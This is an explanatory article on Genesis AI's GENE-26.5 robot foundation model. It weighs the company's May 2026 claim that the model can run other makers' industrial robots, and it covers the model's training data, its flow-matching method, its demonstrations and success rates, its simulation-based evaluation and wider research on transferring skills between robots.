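# Genesis AI's plan to run other makers' industrial robots with its GENE-26.5 model

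## What did Genesis AI tell Reuters in May 2026?

Genesis AI is a robotics company with offices in Paris and in San Carlos, California. On 6 May 2026 it unveiled GENE-26.5, an AI model that controls robots, and a robotic hand close in shape to a human one. According to Marchandon's (2026) Reuters article, *French startup unveils AI model for robots and human-like hand*, the model can run robots from other manufacturers, and the company was in advanced talks with potential customers in France, Germany and Italy. The model would appeal to factories because it could give new abilities to machines they already own.

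The company has since moved towards a robot of its own. *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race* (Popa, 2026) reported the unveiling of that robot, Eno, in June. *French robot maker Genesis raises $500 million at $3.5 billion valuation* (Marchandon and Sterling, 2026) reported in November that Genesis AI would put the United States first and expand more broadly in Europe later.

### Industrial robots and how factories program them

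ISO 8373:2021 defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes", and the International Federation of Robotics' *Industrial robots* adopts that wording. In most factories this is a jointed arm, either bolted down or mounted on a mobile platform. Its owner can change its job in software. IEEE's *Industrial robots* uses that ability to distinguish robots, which a factory can retask for a different part, from single-purpose transfer machines. The same source defines the robot as the arm, its drives and sensors, the programming unit and the controller, which is the computer that turns a commanded movement into motor currents. The end effector, the gripper or other tool at the end of the arm, is a separate item.

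Factories had a record five million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

For decades the standard way to program an industrial robot has been to record waypoints with a teach pendant, a hand-held control unit, according to *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026). An operator moves the arm to each position in turn and stores it, and the controller then replays the sequence. The operator needs to know the particular robot model and stand beside it, and a complicated part with many waypoints takes a long time. *KUKAloha* (2026), a paper on steering construction robots remotely, adds that the pendant's buttons move the arm in small separate steps, which suits recording a program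 but makes fine manipulation inefficient.

Robots can also be programmed without the pendant. In hand-guiding, a worker pushes the arm through the motion, which takes no programming skill but interrupts production. In offline programming, an engineer prepares the path on a computer from design files and loads it later, so nobody has to stand at the robot. But someone still has to understand robot languages, coordinate frames, tools and sensors, and *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) calls programming a persistent bottleneck for that reason. The burden is greatest for plants that often switch between product variants, because each variant can require another round of manual programming. Many manufacturers leave the work to system integrators, firms that combine robots, tools, software and safety equipment into a working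 installation.

A stored path works well when every part arrives in the same place and keeps its shape, but cables do neither. The standard example is wire harnessing, the bundling, routing and taping of cables for cars and electrical equipment. *Harnessing with Twisting* (2024) explains that a wire bends in too many ways for a robot to predict easily, so the robot has to estimate the wire's current shape. It also has to hold the right tension while it presses the wire into a clamp. For this one step of harnessing, the paper's solution is for a single arm to stretch the wire, which straightens it and makes its shape easy to estimate, and then twist it around the gripper until the tension is right.

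A robot foundation model is meant to avoid this job-by-job engineering. It is a large neural network, trained on varied data, that turns camera images, sensor readings and instructions into robot movements for many tasks. Unlike a conventional program, which follows a stored path, the model computes each movement from current images and sensor readings, so ideally a crooked part or sagging cable need not stop the work. Engineers would adapt the model to a new job with a little further training (fine-tuning) or none. A more ambitious hope is that one model could also control many different robot bodies.

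A year before the GENE-26.5 launch, Genesis AI (2025) came out of secrecy with an announcement that called the software of industrial arms "brittle, rigid, and overfitted". Overfitted software is tuned so closely to one situation that it fails in others. Genesis AI has a commercial interest in this criticism because it hopes to displace those products, but the research papers on programming describe much the same problems in milder language.

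### The company and its founders

Zhou Xian is the chief executive of Genesis AI and Théophile Gervet is its president. Leprince-Ringuet (2025), in *Ex-Mistral employee raises $105m for AI and robotics startup*, described Zhou as a recent robotics PhD graduate from Carnegie Mellon University and Gervet as a former scientist at Mistral, the French AI company. Genesis AI, formerly called Genesis Robotics, had 22 employees when it announced its first $105 million of funding in July 2025.

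GENE-26.5 came from a very young company, though sources disagree about when Genesis AI began. Marchandon gives early 2025, while Dina (2026), in *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot*, gives 2024. Leprince-Ringuet wrote at the start of July 2025 that the funding came only six months after launch, which suggests that the company began around the turn of the year and that the two dates are perhaps a few months apart.

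Sources also differ on the company's nationality. Reuters calls it French, whereas The Robot Report's *Genesis AI introduces GENE-26.5 model for more dexterous robot manipulation* (2026) places it in San Carlos and does not mention Paris. The copyright line on the company's website names Genesis AI SAS, and SAS is a French form of company. But the company has had a Californian office from the start, as its 2025 launch announcement was datelined Paris and Palo Alto.

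### The Reuters report, claim by claim

Marchandon writes that, according to Genesis AI, GENE-26.5 can run a range of robots, "including those made by other companies", but does not attribute the claim to a named individual. Marchandon does not identify any makes or models, or say whether the range includes the large arms that weld car bodies or only lighter ones of the kind common in laboratories. It is also unclear whether Genesis AI had already run other makers' robots or expected to be able to. Since the end effector (the hand or gripper at the end of the arm) does not count as part of the robot, the claim could equally describe another firm's arm with a Genesis hand or another firm's complete machine with its own gripper.

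The demonstration in the article does not settle any of this. Reuters saw a video in which a robot cut tomatoes, cracked eggs, solved a Rubik's Cube and played the piano. The robot relied on both the hand and the model for these tasks, and Marchandon does not describe another maker's robot performing them.

Reuters reported that Genesis AI was in advanced talks with potential customers in France, Germany and Italy. The article doesn't attribute this statement, but it presumably came from the company. Genesis AI also said that it was signing customers, but declined to name them. The two statements can both be true, but "signing" could mean that a contract was already in force or still under legal review, and outsiders can't check without the customers' names.

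Gervet told Reuters that the company was prioritising Europe because of the talent there and "the industrial base as a market for us". In an earlier French funding announcement, which the investor Alven (2025) carries on its website, he credited France's pool of AI and robotics engineers for the decision to settle there.

The figures give that second reason some support. Germany, Italy and France are the three largest robot markets in the European Union. The International Federation of Robotics counted just under 25,000 new installations in Germany in 2025 (41% of the EU total), about 7,800 in Italy and almost 4,500 in France. Together they made up roughly three fifths of the EU total, so they are the obvious places to look for European customers. But installations fell that year by 8% in Germany and France and by 11% in Italy, while the United States installed almost 38,500 robots, more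 than the three combined and 12% more than in 2024. Falling installations would hurt a seller of software for robots already in place less than they would hurt a robot maker, but the American market looked better for a company about to launch its own machine.

Vivian Sun, the vice president of commercial and strategy, said engagements will typically run three to five years, depending on what the client needs. That was the only contractual detail the company gave. "Engagements" could mean software, robots, engineering help or some mixture, though the length suggests something more involved than a software download.

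Marchandon lists the automotive, electronics, pharmaceutical and logistics sectors as targets, saying that conventional robots struggle there with delicate or variable tasks such as wire harnessing. This broadly fits the weakness of robots that follow stored paths. The list is not evidence, though, that the model had done paid work in any of these sectors.

According to the article, Genesis AI is also working with partners to gather training data from tens of thousands of industrial workers in sensor-equipped gloves. In November, Dina, citing the technology news site TechCrunch, reported that more than 100 people were wearing the gloves and headset cameras. Unless the two figures count different groups, the May figure looks like a goal that the article described as work already under way. The company's other present-tense statements from that day, including the one about signing customers,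 deserve some of the same caution.

Reuters, not Genesis AI, contributed the remarks on Europe's wish to reindustrialise and depend less on Asian manufacturing, the mention of the German supplier Schaeffler's robotics order book, and the comparison with Linkerbot, a Chinese maker of dexterous hands.

Marchandon does not report a price or form of licence, so a buyer cannot tell whether they would pay per robot, per year or by results. The article names no robot manufacturer as a partner, although the manufacturer normally supplies an industrial robot's controller. In 2025 Genesis AI also said it would release parts of its data engine and foundation model as open source. That would affect what it had left to sell, but the Reuters article does not discuss it.

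Other outlets carried the story but add no independent confirmation. *French startup unveils AI model for robots, human-like hand* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, is a shortened version of the Reuters text that leaves the sentences on other companies' robots and on the three countries unchanged.

### The press release of the same day

Genesis AI's own announcement, published on 6 May, seems to have been written with a different product in mind. *GENE 26.5* (2026) does not mention robots from other makers or the talks in France, Germany and Italy. It presents the model, the hand and the data-gathering glove as parts of one system, and it calls Genesis AI a full-stack company, meaning that it makes the model, the hardware, the control software and the data tools itself. In the release, Gervet says, "By controlling every layer, we can build a cohesive system". The release ends with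 a promise that the company will soon unveil its first general-purpose robot.

The release also describes a different kind of adaptability, in which robots with GENE-26.5 are meant to adjust to new environments and unfamiliar tasks. On its home page from the same month, Genesis AI likewise states the goal of deploying the model "out of the box across new tasks and new environments". Neither text mentions adapting to new robots. The Robot Report's article that day, which was based on the release, doesn't mention that the model was supposed to run other makers' machines either.

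The company had the idea before it spoke to Reuters. In July 2025 Gervet wrote on LinkedIn, in a post that Leprince-Ringuet quotes, that Genesis AI would train models able to "control any robot, for any task, anywhere". The launch announcement that month described a "universal" foundation model and a "horizontal" platform, meaning a common layer on which many different users build. It also called the company full-stack, so Genesis AI had both ambitions from the beginning. By May 2026 its press release no longer used the words "universal" and "horizontal", and the company described itself as a builder of general-purpose robots. What it told Reuters was closer to its language of 2025.

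Neither Gervet nor Sun is on record as saying that Genesis AI planned to sell control of other makers' robots, though it is fair to infer such a plan from the Reuters article. In it, the company says that its model can run other firms' machines and that it is signing customers for engagements of several years, which suggests that customers would be paying for that ability. But the article never connects the two statements or specifies which robots the customers would use. Some or all of them may have been discussing the robot promised in the press release.

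## How does GENE-26.5 work, and what has it been shown to do?

The fullest account of how GENE-26.5 works is a technical post Genesis AI published on 7 May 2026. The company describes the model as the first public release in its GENE family, and the number stands for the year and month. Genesis AI doesn't seem to have replaced it since, as *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning* (Voss, 2026) still listed GENE-26.5 as the company's foundation model on 22 November.

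The post describes handling objects as the hardest part of robotics. A mobile robot avoids contact, and a walking robot pushes against ground that mostly stays still. A robot that handles objects has to touch things whose weight, shape and friction it doesn't know, and an error of a few millimetres can make it fail. Errors also build up over a long job. Genesis AI argues that a better model cannot make up for a clumsy hand, a slow controller or poor data, which is its technical reason for building the full stack itself.

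### Learning from people

Little data exists for training robots. Language models train on text that people wrote for other reasons, but almost nobody has recorded hands at work in a form that a robot can use. The usual solution is teleoperation, in which an operator steers the robot while a computer records the commands. These recordings fit the robot exactly, but every hour of recording occupies both an operator and a robot.

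Genesis AI gets most of its data from people doing things with their hands, and it combines three kinds of recording. The most precise comes from a sensor glove, which tracks the fingers with an electromagnetic field and measures touch across the hand. Head-worn cameras capture a wider range of ordinary work, but the footage is noisy and the hand often hides the object it holds. Internet video, mostly filmed from across the room, covers far more activities but contains the least information about what each finger did.

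By May the company and its partners had collected more than 200,000 hours of such data. Genesis AI does not break the total down, but gloves probably account for a small part of it. Dina's figure of just over 100 people wearing gloves and cameras dates from six months later, and 100 people would need a full working year to record 200,000 hours. Most of the total was presumably video, which is much easier to gather, though a robot learns less from each hour of it.

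The glove is meant to change that balance by being cheap and easy to wear on the job. Genesis AI says in its press release that the hardware costs a hundredth as much as "typical options" and that, in internal tests, the glove gathered data up to five times as efficiently as teleoperation. Popa gives a price of $300, which would put the typical option at about $30,000. The company does not name the product it used for comparison, and the fivefold figure is a best case. Even at several times $300, though, the glove would cost little compared with a robot and a trained operator.

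### The hand that matches the glove

Recordings of human hands help only if the robot's hand can make similar movements. A two-finger gripper cannot copy a person who turns a screwdriver between thumb and fingers. Even a five-finger robot hand usually has joints in slightly different places from a person's, so engineers write retargeting software, which converts each human pose into the nearest pose the robot can reach. This conversion loses some detail.

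The company designed Genesis Hand 1.0 to avoid that step. It is the size of a human hand and has 20 degrees of freedom, each with its own motor. The motors drive the joints directly and are "back-drivable", meaning a push from outside can turn them, so a finger gives way when it meets an obstacle. Soft material covers the palm and fingers and deforms a little on contact, as skin does. The glove has the same layout, and the company describes a 1:1:1 match between glove, human hand and robot hand. If a worker bends the middle joint of an index finger by 30 degrees, the robot's corresponding joint can bend by the same amount.

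Genesis AI calls the resulting transfer of information "near-lossless" but gives no measurement of the loss. A human hand also has more than 20 independent movements, and it senses temperature and slip in ways the post doesn't discuss.

The demonstrations probably did not use the new Genesis Hand 1.0, a point most of the launch coverage missed. According to the technical post, GENE-26.5 "currently runs on a hardware platform that is already highly dexterous", and Genesis Hand 1.0 is "the next step in our hardware roadmap". So the model was running on some other hand in May. Reuters had the impression that the robot in the video used the new hand.

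The post does not identify the other hand. It may come from Wuji or Sharpa, since the company's simulator includes their hands alongside its own. Wuji is a Shenzhen firm whose current five-finger hand also has 20 degrees of freedom, according to EconoTimes' *Agile Robots’ Agile ONE SN Pairs Nvidia Tech With Two Wuji Hands*. But this is only a hint, because companies simulate plenty of hardware that they never use in a demonstration. The close match between glove, person and robot that is central to Genesis AI's method was still partly a plan when the company released the videos.

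### How the model turns data into movement

GENE-26.5 learns from several kinds of data, each missing different information. Head-camera footage has images, an estimate of the hand's position and some language. Glove recordings add touch and measure the fingers more accurately. Robot recordings contain the commands that moved the motors. Internet text and video have no touch data, hand measurements or motor commands. Genesis AI trains one model on all of this data using flow matching, a method that Yaron Lipman and colleagues introduced in 2022 and that many image generators also use.

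Flow matching solves a problem that arises when a machine learns by copying people. Suppose a robot has to reach past a cup, and half the people in the recordings went 10 cm to the right of it while half went 10 cm to the left. A network trained to predict a single answer with the smallest average squared error will predict the middle path, and the robot will knock over the cup. Flow matching lets the model learn both good paths and pick one.

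In flow matching, the network learns to turn random numbers into plausible movements, a little at a time. The standard version mixes a recorded example $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network sees the mixture $x_t$, the value of $t$ and the context $c$, such as camera images and an instruction. It has to predict the direction and speed that lead from the noise to the example, which is simply $x_1 - x_0$. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average squared error of its prediction $v_\theta$ as small as possible:

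$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x_1 - x_0)\big\rVert^2$$

For the cup, the movement can be described by one number, the sideways distance in centimetres, with right as positive. In a recording where the person went right, $x_1$ might be 10, and the randomly drawn noise value $x_0$ might be $-2$. At $t = 0.25$ the mixture is $0.75 \times (-2) + 0.25 \times 10 = 1$, and the correct answer is $10 - (-2) = 12$. If the network predicts 9, its squared error is $(12 - 9)^2 = 9$, and training adjusts the weights slightly to bring the prediction closer to 12. This is repeated many millions of times with different recordings, noise values and times.

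To produce a movement, the trained model starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the draw is 4, and the model takes four equal steps. A perfectly trained network would first move the value to 3.0 and then to 2.4, because early on the mixture gives little evidence of which side it came from, so the predictions stay near the middle. Halfway through, a positive value is good evidence for the right-hand route, so the next step takes the value to 3.5 and the last to 10.0. If the draw had been −4, the same steps would have ended at −10, so the robot goes round the cup on one side or the other and never through it.

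A real movement with two 20-joint hands takes 40 numbers at every moment for the fingers alone, and more for the arms. The model generates all these numbers together as one trajectory, so that the left hand's planned motion fits the right hand's and each moment follows from the one before.

This is the general form of flow matching. Genesis AI names the method in its post but gives no formula, full architecture or parameter count, and it may well use a variant. The post does describe an unusually broad application. Many robot models generate only actions, but GENE-26.5 is supposed to learn the joint distribution of language, images, body position, touch and action, meaning how all of them tend to occur together. The model can then treat any part missing from a recording as noise and fill it in.

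In principle, one network can do several tasks this way. Given the images and an instruction, it fills in the action, which is ordinary robot control. Given the images before and after an action, it can infer the action, which is how it might still learn something about movement from silent internet video. Given the present scene and an action, it can generate the likely next images and so act as a simulator. The post also allows for borrowing knowledge from existing models, either ones that link pictures with language or ones that generate video in response to actions, but it doesn't name any that GENE-26.5 uses or report how well the model performs the tasks other than control.

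Training then happens in two stages. The model first learns general skills from the large mixed collection, then adapts to a particular robot's body using a small amount of data from that robot. Human recordings show where a hand went but contain nothing about the delays in a robot's motors, so the robot has to follow commands closely for skills learned from those recordings to transfer. This is partly why Genesis AI replaced the controller on its arms. After training, the model generates one stretch of movement at a time and sends it to the controller.

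### The demonstrations

The launch videos are the most visible evidence, and they cover an impressive range. Genesis AI chose the tasks to test precise placement, timing, the number of contacts, their coordination and the use of tools. Leaving aside the Rubik's Cube and the piano, which need separate treatment, the robot did the following:

| Task | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Cooking | Worked for four minutes through more than 20 steps, cracked an egg with one hand, turned a tomato with one hand while cutting it with the other, and used a whisk, spatula and frying pan |
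| Laboratory work | Fitted a tip to a pipette, moved liquid from a beaker to a tube, screwed on a 1 cm cap, pressed the small button that opens a centrifuge and loaded the tube |
| Smoothie | Prepared the drink from raw ingredients under language instructions, handled a thin straw and its plastic cover, and flipped the straw around within one hand |
| Grasping | Held four objects of different sizes in one hand, each with a different grip, and sorted them into bins |
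| Wire harnessing | Bundled cables, hung them on stands and wrapped them in tape, using both hands |

The company says that the robot worked autonomously, that the videos play at actual speed, and that a single model with one set of weights performed every task except the piano. Using a single model matters because separate programs, each tuned for one video, would be much less interesting.

Wire harnessing is the demonstration closest to work factories might pay for. As far as the post describes it, GENE-26.5 handled loose cables and sticky tape in sequence without stretching the wire first, whereas *Harnessing with Twisting* automated a single step. However, a production harness can have dozens of branches and has to meet tolerances, and the post gives no success rate, cycle time or quality check for the task.

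In the Rubik's Cube demonstration, GENE-26.5 turned the cube but did not work out the solution. An external solver, which is ordinary software, chose each turn and translated it into a language instruction for the model to carry out. The press release refers to "high-speed reasoning" here, but the model did only the physical part. That part is still difficult, because each hand has to hold the cube steady while the other turns a face, and a small misalignment jams the next move. OpenAI did this with a single robot hand in 2019, and Genesis AI believes its own robot is the first general-purpose two-handed one to do it.

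The company trained a separate policy (a program that chooses a robot's actions) to play the piano, using reinforcement learning in simulation. The program tried many actions and became more likely to repeat those that scored well, with human demonstrations guiding the search. The company included the piano to test how fast and accurately its control system could follow commands and, in its own words, "for fun". The performance therefore provides evidence about the controller and the hand, but little about whether the general model can learn new work.

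The model had trained on each task before performing it. For most of the difficult skills, Genesis AI used less than an hour of robot data on that task, or fewer than 200 recorded attempts for skills shorter than 20 seconds. That is a small amount by the standards of robot learning, and an engineer could collect it in a day or two, including resets and failed attempts.

But robot data is only part of what the model needs. According to an article on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit, Zhou told Business Insider that a complex 30-second skill takes less than 30 minutes of robot data and a few hours of human data. The headline figure in the technical post omits those human hours. If customers' tasks need them too, somebody will have to perform each job in gloves for a few hours before the robot can learn it. That would still be far less work than programming a robot by hand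 to handle cables, if that is possible at all.

### How often it succeeds

A video proves that a robot did something at least once. The text of the technical post gives no success rates, although the company had some. According to Notebookcheck's *Amazing fine motor control*, Genesis AI told Business Insider that many individual steps succeed 90 to 95% of the time. Cracking an egg with one hand and moving sliced tomato on a knife succeed only about 50 to 60% of the time. The robot works at 60 to 70% of human speed. (The summary at the top of the Notebookcheck article gives 60 to 70% as the success rate for difficult tasks, but this contradicts the article's own text and looks like a mix-up with the speed.)

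These figures are candid for a launch week, but they don't support the press release's claim that robots can now do what only human hands could "and do it reliably, at scale". Suppose the cooking sequence has exactly 20 steps, of which 18 succeed 95% of the time and the two hard ones 55%. If each step succeeds or fails independently and the robot never recovers from an error, it will complete the meal in about 12% of attempts, since $0.95^{18} \times 0.55^2 \approx 0.12$. If the easier steps succeed only 90% of the time, the figure falls below 5%. A robot that notices a failure and tries again would do better, perhaps much better, though retrying can't fix some errors, such as dropping an egg. The company has not given a success rate for the whole sequence.

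Factory tasks are usually shorter than cooking a meal, and an engineer can often redesign the fixture or the part to remove the hardest step. But a station that performs one operation a minute with a 95% success rate would fail an average of three times an hour, and someone would have to clear each failure.

Speed matters less than it may seem, because a robot working at two thirds of human pace can also work a second and third shift. For the piano playing, Notebookcheck reports around 130 keystrokes a minute, or about two a second, which is hard to reconcile with the press release's description of the composition as "ultra-fast". Perhaps the figure is the tempo of the piece.

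Nobody outside the company seems to have tested the model. The Robot Report repeated the press release, attributing its claims to the company, and Notebookcheck relied on the videos and the interview. Notebookcheck also noted that some Reddit users doubted the scenes were authentic, but those users offered no particular evidence. The company admits that its robot drops every other egg, so it probably didn't fake the videos. A more realistic worry is that it showed only its best attempts, since viewers can't tell how many came before each video.

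### Tests in simulation

Most of Genesis AI's evidence comes from its simulator, Genesis World. The founders' group released an early version before the company existed. Genesis AI uses the simulator mainly to evaluate GENE-26.5, whereas most robotics teams that use simulation do so to produce training data.

Developers can test a robot model in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model looks at recorded situations and predicts what the person or robot did next. This is quick, but it doesn't show how the model's mistakes would affect later steps. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it sees next, so a slightly crooked grasp at the start can make the task fail at the end. Genesis AI found that larger models and more computing power steadily reduced the prediction error in open-loop tests, much as they do for language models.

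Genesis AI's own later findings suggest that this result is weak evidence of usefulness. The company's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026), published on 27 May, describes three models whose open-loop scores did not reflect their differences in real performance, so closed-loop tests are a better guide.

A typical evaluation at Genesis AI covers hundreds of tasks with hundreds of attempts at each, and would occupy one physical robot and one operator for more than 200 hours. The simulator completes it in under half an hour and gives exactly the same result when an engineer repeats the evaluation.

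For the May launch, the company tested the model in simulation on a wide set of tasks, varying the lighting, backgrounds, objects, layouts and instructions, and plotted its performance against the amount of pre-training data. The model did better as the pre-training data grew, though it had no training examples for these tasks. Each point on the plot covers 200 test set-ups and over 150 hours of simulated robot time, or about 45 minutes per set-up, so the model must have attempted each one many times. The whole plot would have taken 2,700 hours on real robots, so it has at most 18 points. The text of the post does not include the size of the improvement, so a reader cannot tell from it whether more data raised the success rate from 20% to 30% or from 20% to 80%.

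Genesis AI kept simulated data out of the model's pre-training to make the test fair, since a model that had practised in the simulator might score well by learning the simulator's quirks. This is good practice, but the company's press release gave a different impression, describing a "self-evolving cycle where AI trains the AI in a fully virtual environment". Three weeks later the company called self-evolving AI its "north star", or long-term aim.

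### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

A simulated score is useful only if the real robot would earn a similar one. Genesis World is designed to reproduce everything that could affect the result, including the appearance of materials under a given light, the friction in a joint, and the timing of the controller. Its renderer traces rays of light as they bounce around the scene, and the developers aim to produce a full high-definition image in four milliseconds or less.

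Soft objects such as cables are especially troublesome, because the simulator has to work out how they bend and how they push back on the robot at the same moment. In Genesis World, one part of the software first predicts how far each joint would turn if nothing were in the way. A second part then looks for a movement in which no object passes through another, and it pays a penalty for departing from the prediction. For a single joint with effective mass $m$, predicted movement $p$ and actual movement $d$, the penalty is

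$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}\,m\,(d-p)^2$$

Without contact, the penalty is smallest when $d = p$, so the joint moves as predicted. If a taut cable stops the joint short, $d$ has to differ from $p$, and the penalty is larger for a heavy link than for a light one. A heavy arm therefore pushes the cable aside where a light finger would stop. The full version makes this choice for all joints together.

To find the remaining errors, the developers run the simulator and the physical robot side by side from the same starting position. They can feed the model images from the real camera and joint readings from the simulator, the reverse, or a blend. If the two runs diverge after the developers swap one input, they know to check that input for the error.

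The company then compared the simulator's scores with real ones by running three models, called Small, Medium and Large, on 14 tasks in both settings, with 200 attempts per task. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 0.93. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

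This is a strong result, and 200 attempts per task is a lot of work on physical robots. But Genesis AI's phrase that the simulated and real results "correlate at 89%" could easily be misread as meaning that the simulator is right 90% of the time. Correlation also ignores constant errors, so it would still be perfect if every simulated score were 20 percentage points too high, and a customer who relied on those scores would be badly disappointed. If the points represent individual tasks, as seems likely, some of the agreement may come from easy tasks being easy in both settings.

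The company used a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation, for choosing between models. When the simulator ranks two models in the wrong order, the violation is the gap between their real success rates. For example, if the real rates are 70% and 68%, the violation is 0.02. The average of each model's worst violation was 0.017, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.047, so the simulator misordered only models that were nearly equal. However, the test covered only three models, all from the same company.

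The evidence supports using Genesis World as a development tool. It gives less support for using the simulated scores to predict factory performance, because the 14 tasks came from Genesis AI and ran on equipment that its engineers had measured in detail. A cable plant in Bavaria would have different lighting, parts and wear.

Genesis AI warns that a model that scores 80% under normal conditions may do far worse when the lighting changes, the camera shifts or the instruction is reworded. The company therefore changes one condition at a time and records what share of its original score the model keeps. For example, a model that falls from 80% to 60% in dim light has kept three quarters of its score. These results would be very useful to a buyer, but the text of the post contains no values for any model.

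### Learning a new task in half an hour

The last group of tests, again on physical robots, comes closest to what a customer would experience. Genesis AI used tasks that it had kept out of pre-training and gave the model about 20 to 30 minutes of data for each. It also included harder tasks like those in the videos. Models pre-trained on more data learned the new tasks faster, needed fewer examples and performed better in the end.

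If this trend continues, each new job will need less preparation than the one before. The company calls the end point "instant deployment", where a robot starts useful work in an unfamiliar workplace with little or no further training. GENE-26.5 is still some distance from that. In the simulated tests it improved without task-specific training, but Genesis AI still fine-tuned it for the skills it chose to show in public.

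Needing only half an hour of data per task would appeal to a plant that changes products every few weeks, if the robot then worked well enough to be left running. The text of the post doesn't give the model's success rates after that half hour, and the task set is internal, so other laboratories can't test their own models on it for comparison. The tests also used the same robot throughout, so they measured how quickly the model learns a new task on equipment it already knows. In a factory with its own arms, the model would also have to learn to control a different robot.

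## Can one model run robots built by other firms?

Robotics researchers call the transfer of skills between different robots cross-embodiment transfer. A robot's embodiment is the body that a model controls, meaning its arms, hands, sensors and controller. In tests from 2025 and 2026, some models performed almost as well on an unfamiliar robot, while others barely worked. Genesis AI's launch material contains no such test of GENE-26.5, so most of the evidence on the company's claim comes from other companies and laboratories.

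### What changes from one robot to another

At each step, a robot model produces a list of numbers whose length depends on the robot. A six-joint arm with a simple gripper needs 7 numbers, one for each joint and one for the gripper's opening. Two seven-joint arms with 20-degree-of-freedom hands need $2 \times (7 + 20) = 54$. Most of these control fingers, so they have no counterpart on the smaller robot.

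Robots with the same number of joints can still need different commands. Take an arm with two links of equal length $L$ and an elbow between them. If the angle inside the elbow is $\theta$, the distance from shoulder to hand is

$$d = 2L\sin(\theta/2)$$

An arm with two 50 cm links reaches an object 60 cm from its shoulder by setting its elbow to 74°. On an arm with two 40 cm links, the same angle puts the hand only 48 cm away, and reaching the object takes an angle of 97°. If the object were 90 cm away, the shorter arm could not reach it at any angle, and the model would need a different plan.

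Even recordings from the same type of robot may be inconsistent. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a robot model trained on data from many laboratories. The team found that some datasets used different conventions for the same robot's joint angles. It also checked whether recorded commands matched the movements that followed, and threw out 81% of the episodes from Universal Robots-type arms in one collection.

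Camera views also differ between robots. A camera mounted 20 cm higher shows the same part at a different size and angle, and the robot's own arm, often visible in the picture, looks different too. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a research review, also lists differences in reach and in what the motors can do. Because of these differences, robots have to carry out the same task in different ways.

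Touch is a particular problem for GENE-26.5 because part of its training data comes from touch-sensitive gloves, and an ordinary factory gripper may have no touch sensors. In principle the model could fill in the missing readings from camera images, as it does with other missing data, but that would give only a guess at how hard the gripper was pressing. For much the same reason, the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that dexterity can come from video alone, according to an i-SCOOP article on GENE-26.5.

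Robots also accept commands at different rates. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the American company Physical Intelligence that plans 50 commands at a time. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a plan covers one second. Its UR5e arms, made by Universal Robots, take 20 a second, so the same plan covers two and a half seconds.

### Ways to bridge the differences

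Engineers can define a command format large enough for many robots. The Qwen team's format has 80 numbers, with 29 for each of two arms and 22 in reserve. Each arm's 29 numbers are 7 joint positions, 9 for the position and orientation of the end effector, 1 for a gripper and 12 for finger joints. A six-joint arm with a gripper uses 16 of the 80 numbers, and training ignores the rest. Two 20-joint hands need 40 finger numbers. The format provides 24, but the other 16 would fit in the reserve.

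Even in a common format, the same motion can still look different on two robots, so the Qwen team describes hand movements relative to the camera, for example as 5 cm to the right in the picture. Each robot's own software then calculates joint angles that produce the movement, which is called inverse kinematics. In the elbow example, both arms would receive the same command and only this calculation would differ. One version of the model also reads a short history of its commands and their results, which gives it clues about the robot it is controlling.

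Nvidia's GR00T instead has separate input and output layers for each robot around a shared core, as *Contact-Aware Modality Augmentation for Fine-Tuning Robot Foundation Policies* (2025) explains. In its simplest form, such an arrangement looks like this:

$$h = A_r\,s, \qquad a = B_r\,z$$

Here $s$ is the list of joint readings from robot $r$, and the matrix $A_r$ turns it into a list $h$ of standard length. The shared network combines $h$ with the images and the instruction to produce $z$, and $B_r$ turns $z$ into the right number of commands, $a$. If the standard length is 1,000, $B_r$ has 7,000 adjustable weights for the robot that takes 7 numbers and 54,000 for the one that takes 54. This makes it easy to add a robot of any shape, but the new layers start out untrained, so somebody has to record data on that robot before the model can move it sensibly.

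In practice, companies usually fine-tune the model on the new robot whichever design they choose, and GENE-26.5's second training stage serves the same purpose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a model trained on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot with simple grippers, and then fine-tuned with a small amount of data from a pair of Franka arms. On the Franka arms, it succeeded in 63% of attempts on average, about as good as, or slightly better than, a specialised model trained for each task. It also coped much better than the specialised models when the scene or the shape of an object changed.

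A company can also avoid much of the problem by fitting the same hand to different arms. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes UMI, a system in which people record demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and different arms then follow the gripper's path. Genesis AI could do something similar by bolting its hands to a customer's arms. Forty of the 54 commands would keep their meaning, and the arms would only have to bring the wrists to the right places.

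### Tests on familiar robots

Modern research on this question began with Open X-Embodiment, which pooled recordings of 527 skills from 22 robots at 21 institutions. According to *Physical AI*, a version of Google's RT-1 model trained on this pool beat the original methods in four of the five settings that had little data of their own. Where data was plentiful, it did no better than an RT-1 trained for the specific robot.

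*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tested transfer more directly. Google DeepMind ran one model, with the same weights, on the ALOHA robot, a pair of Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid. It then gave each robot tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data. ALOHA, for instance, had to hang tools on a vertical panel and unplug cables, although nearly all its data came from tabletop work. The model could complete some of these tasks from start to finish, while models trained on a single robot did poorly.

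The developers also used a training method called Motion Transfer, which is meant to find what the robots' movements have in common. It helped on ALOHA and Franka but had less effect on the humanoid. The developers suggest it works less well when the robots' bodies are very different.

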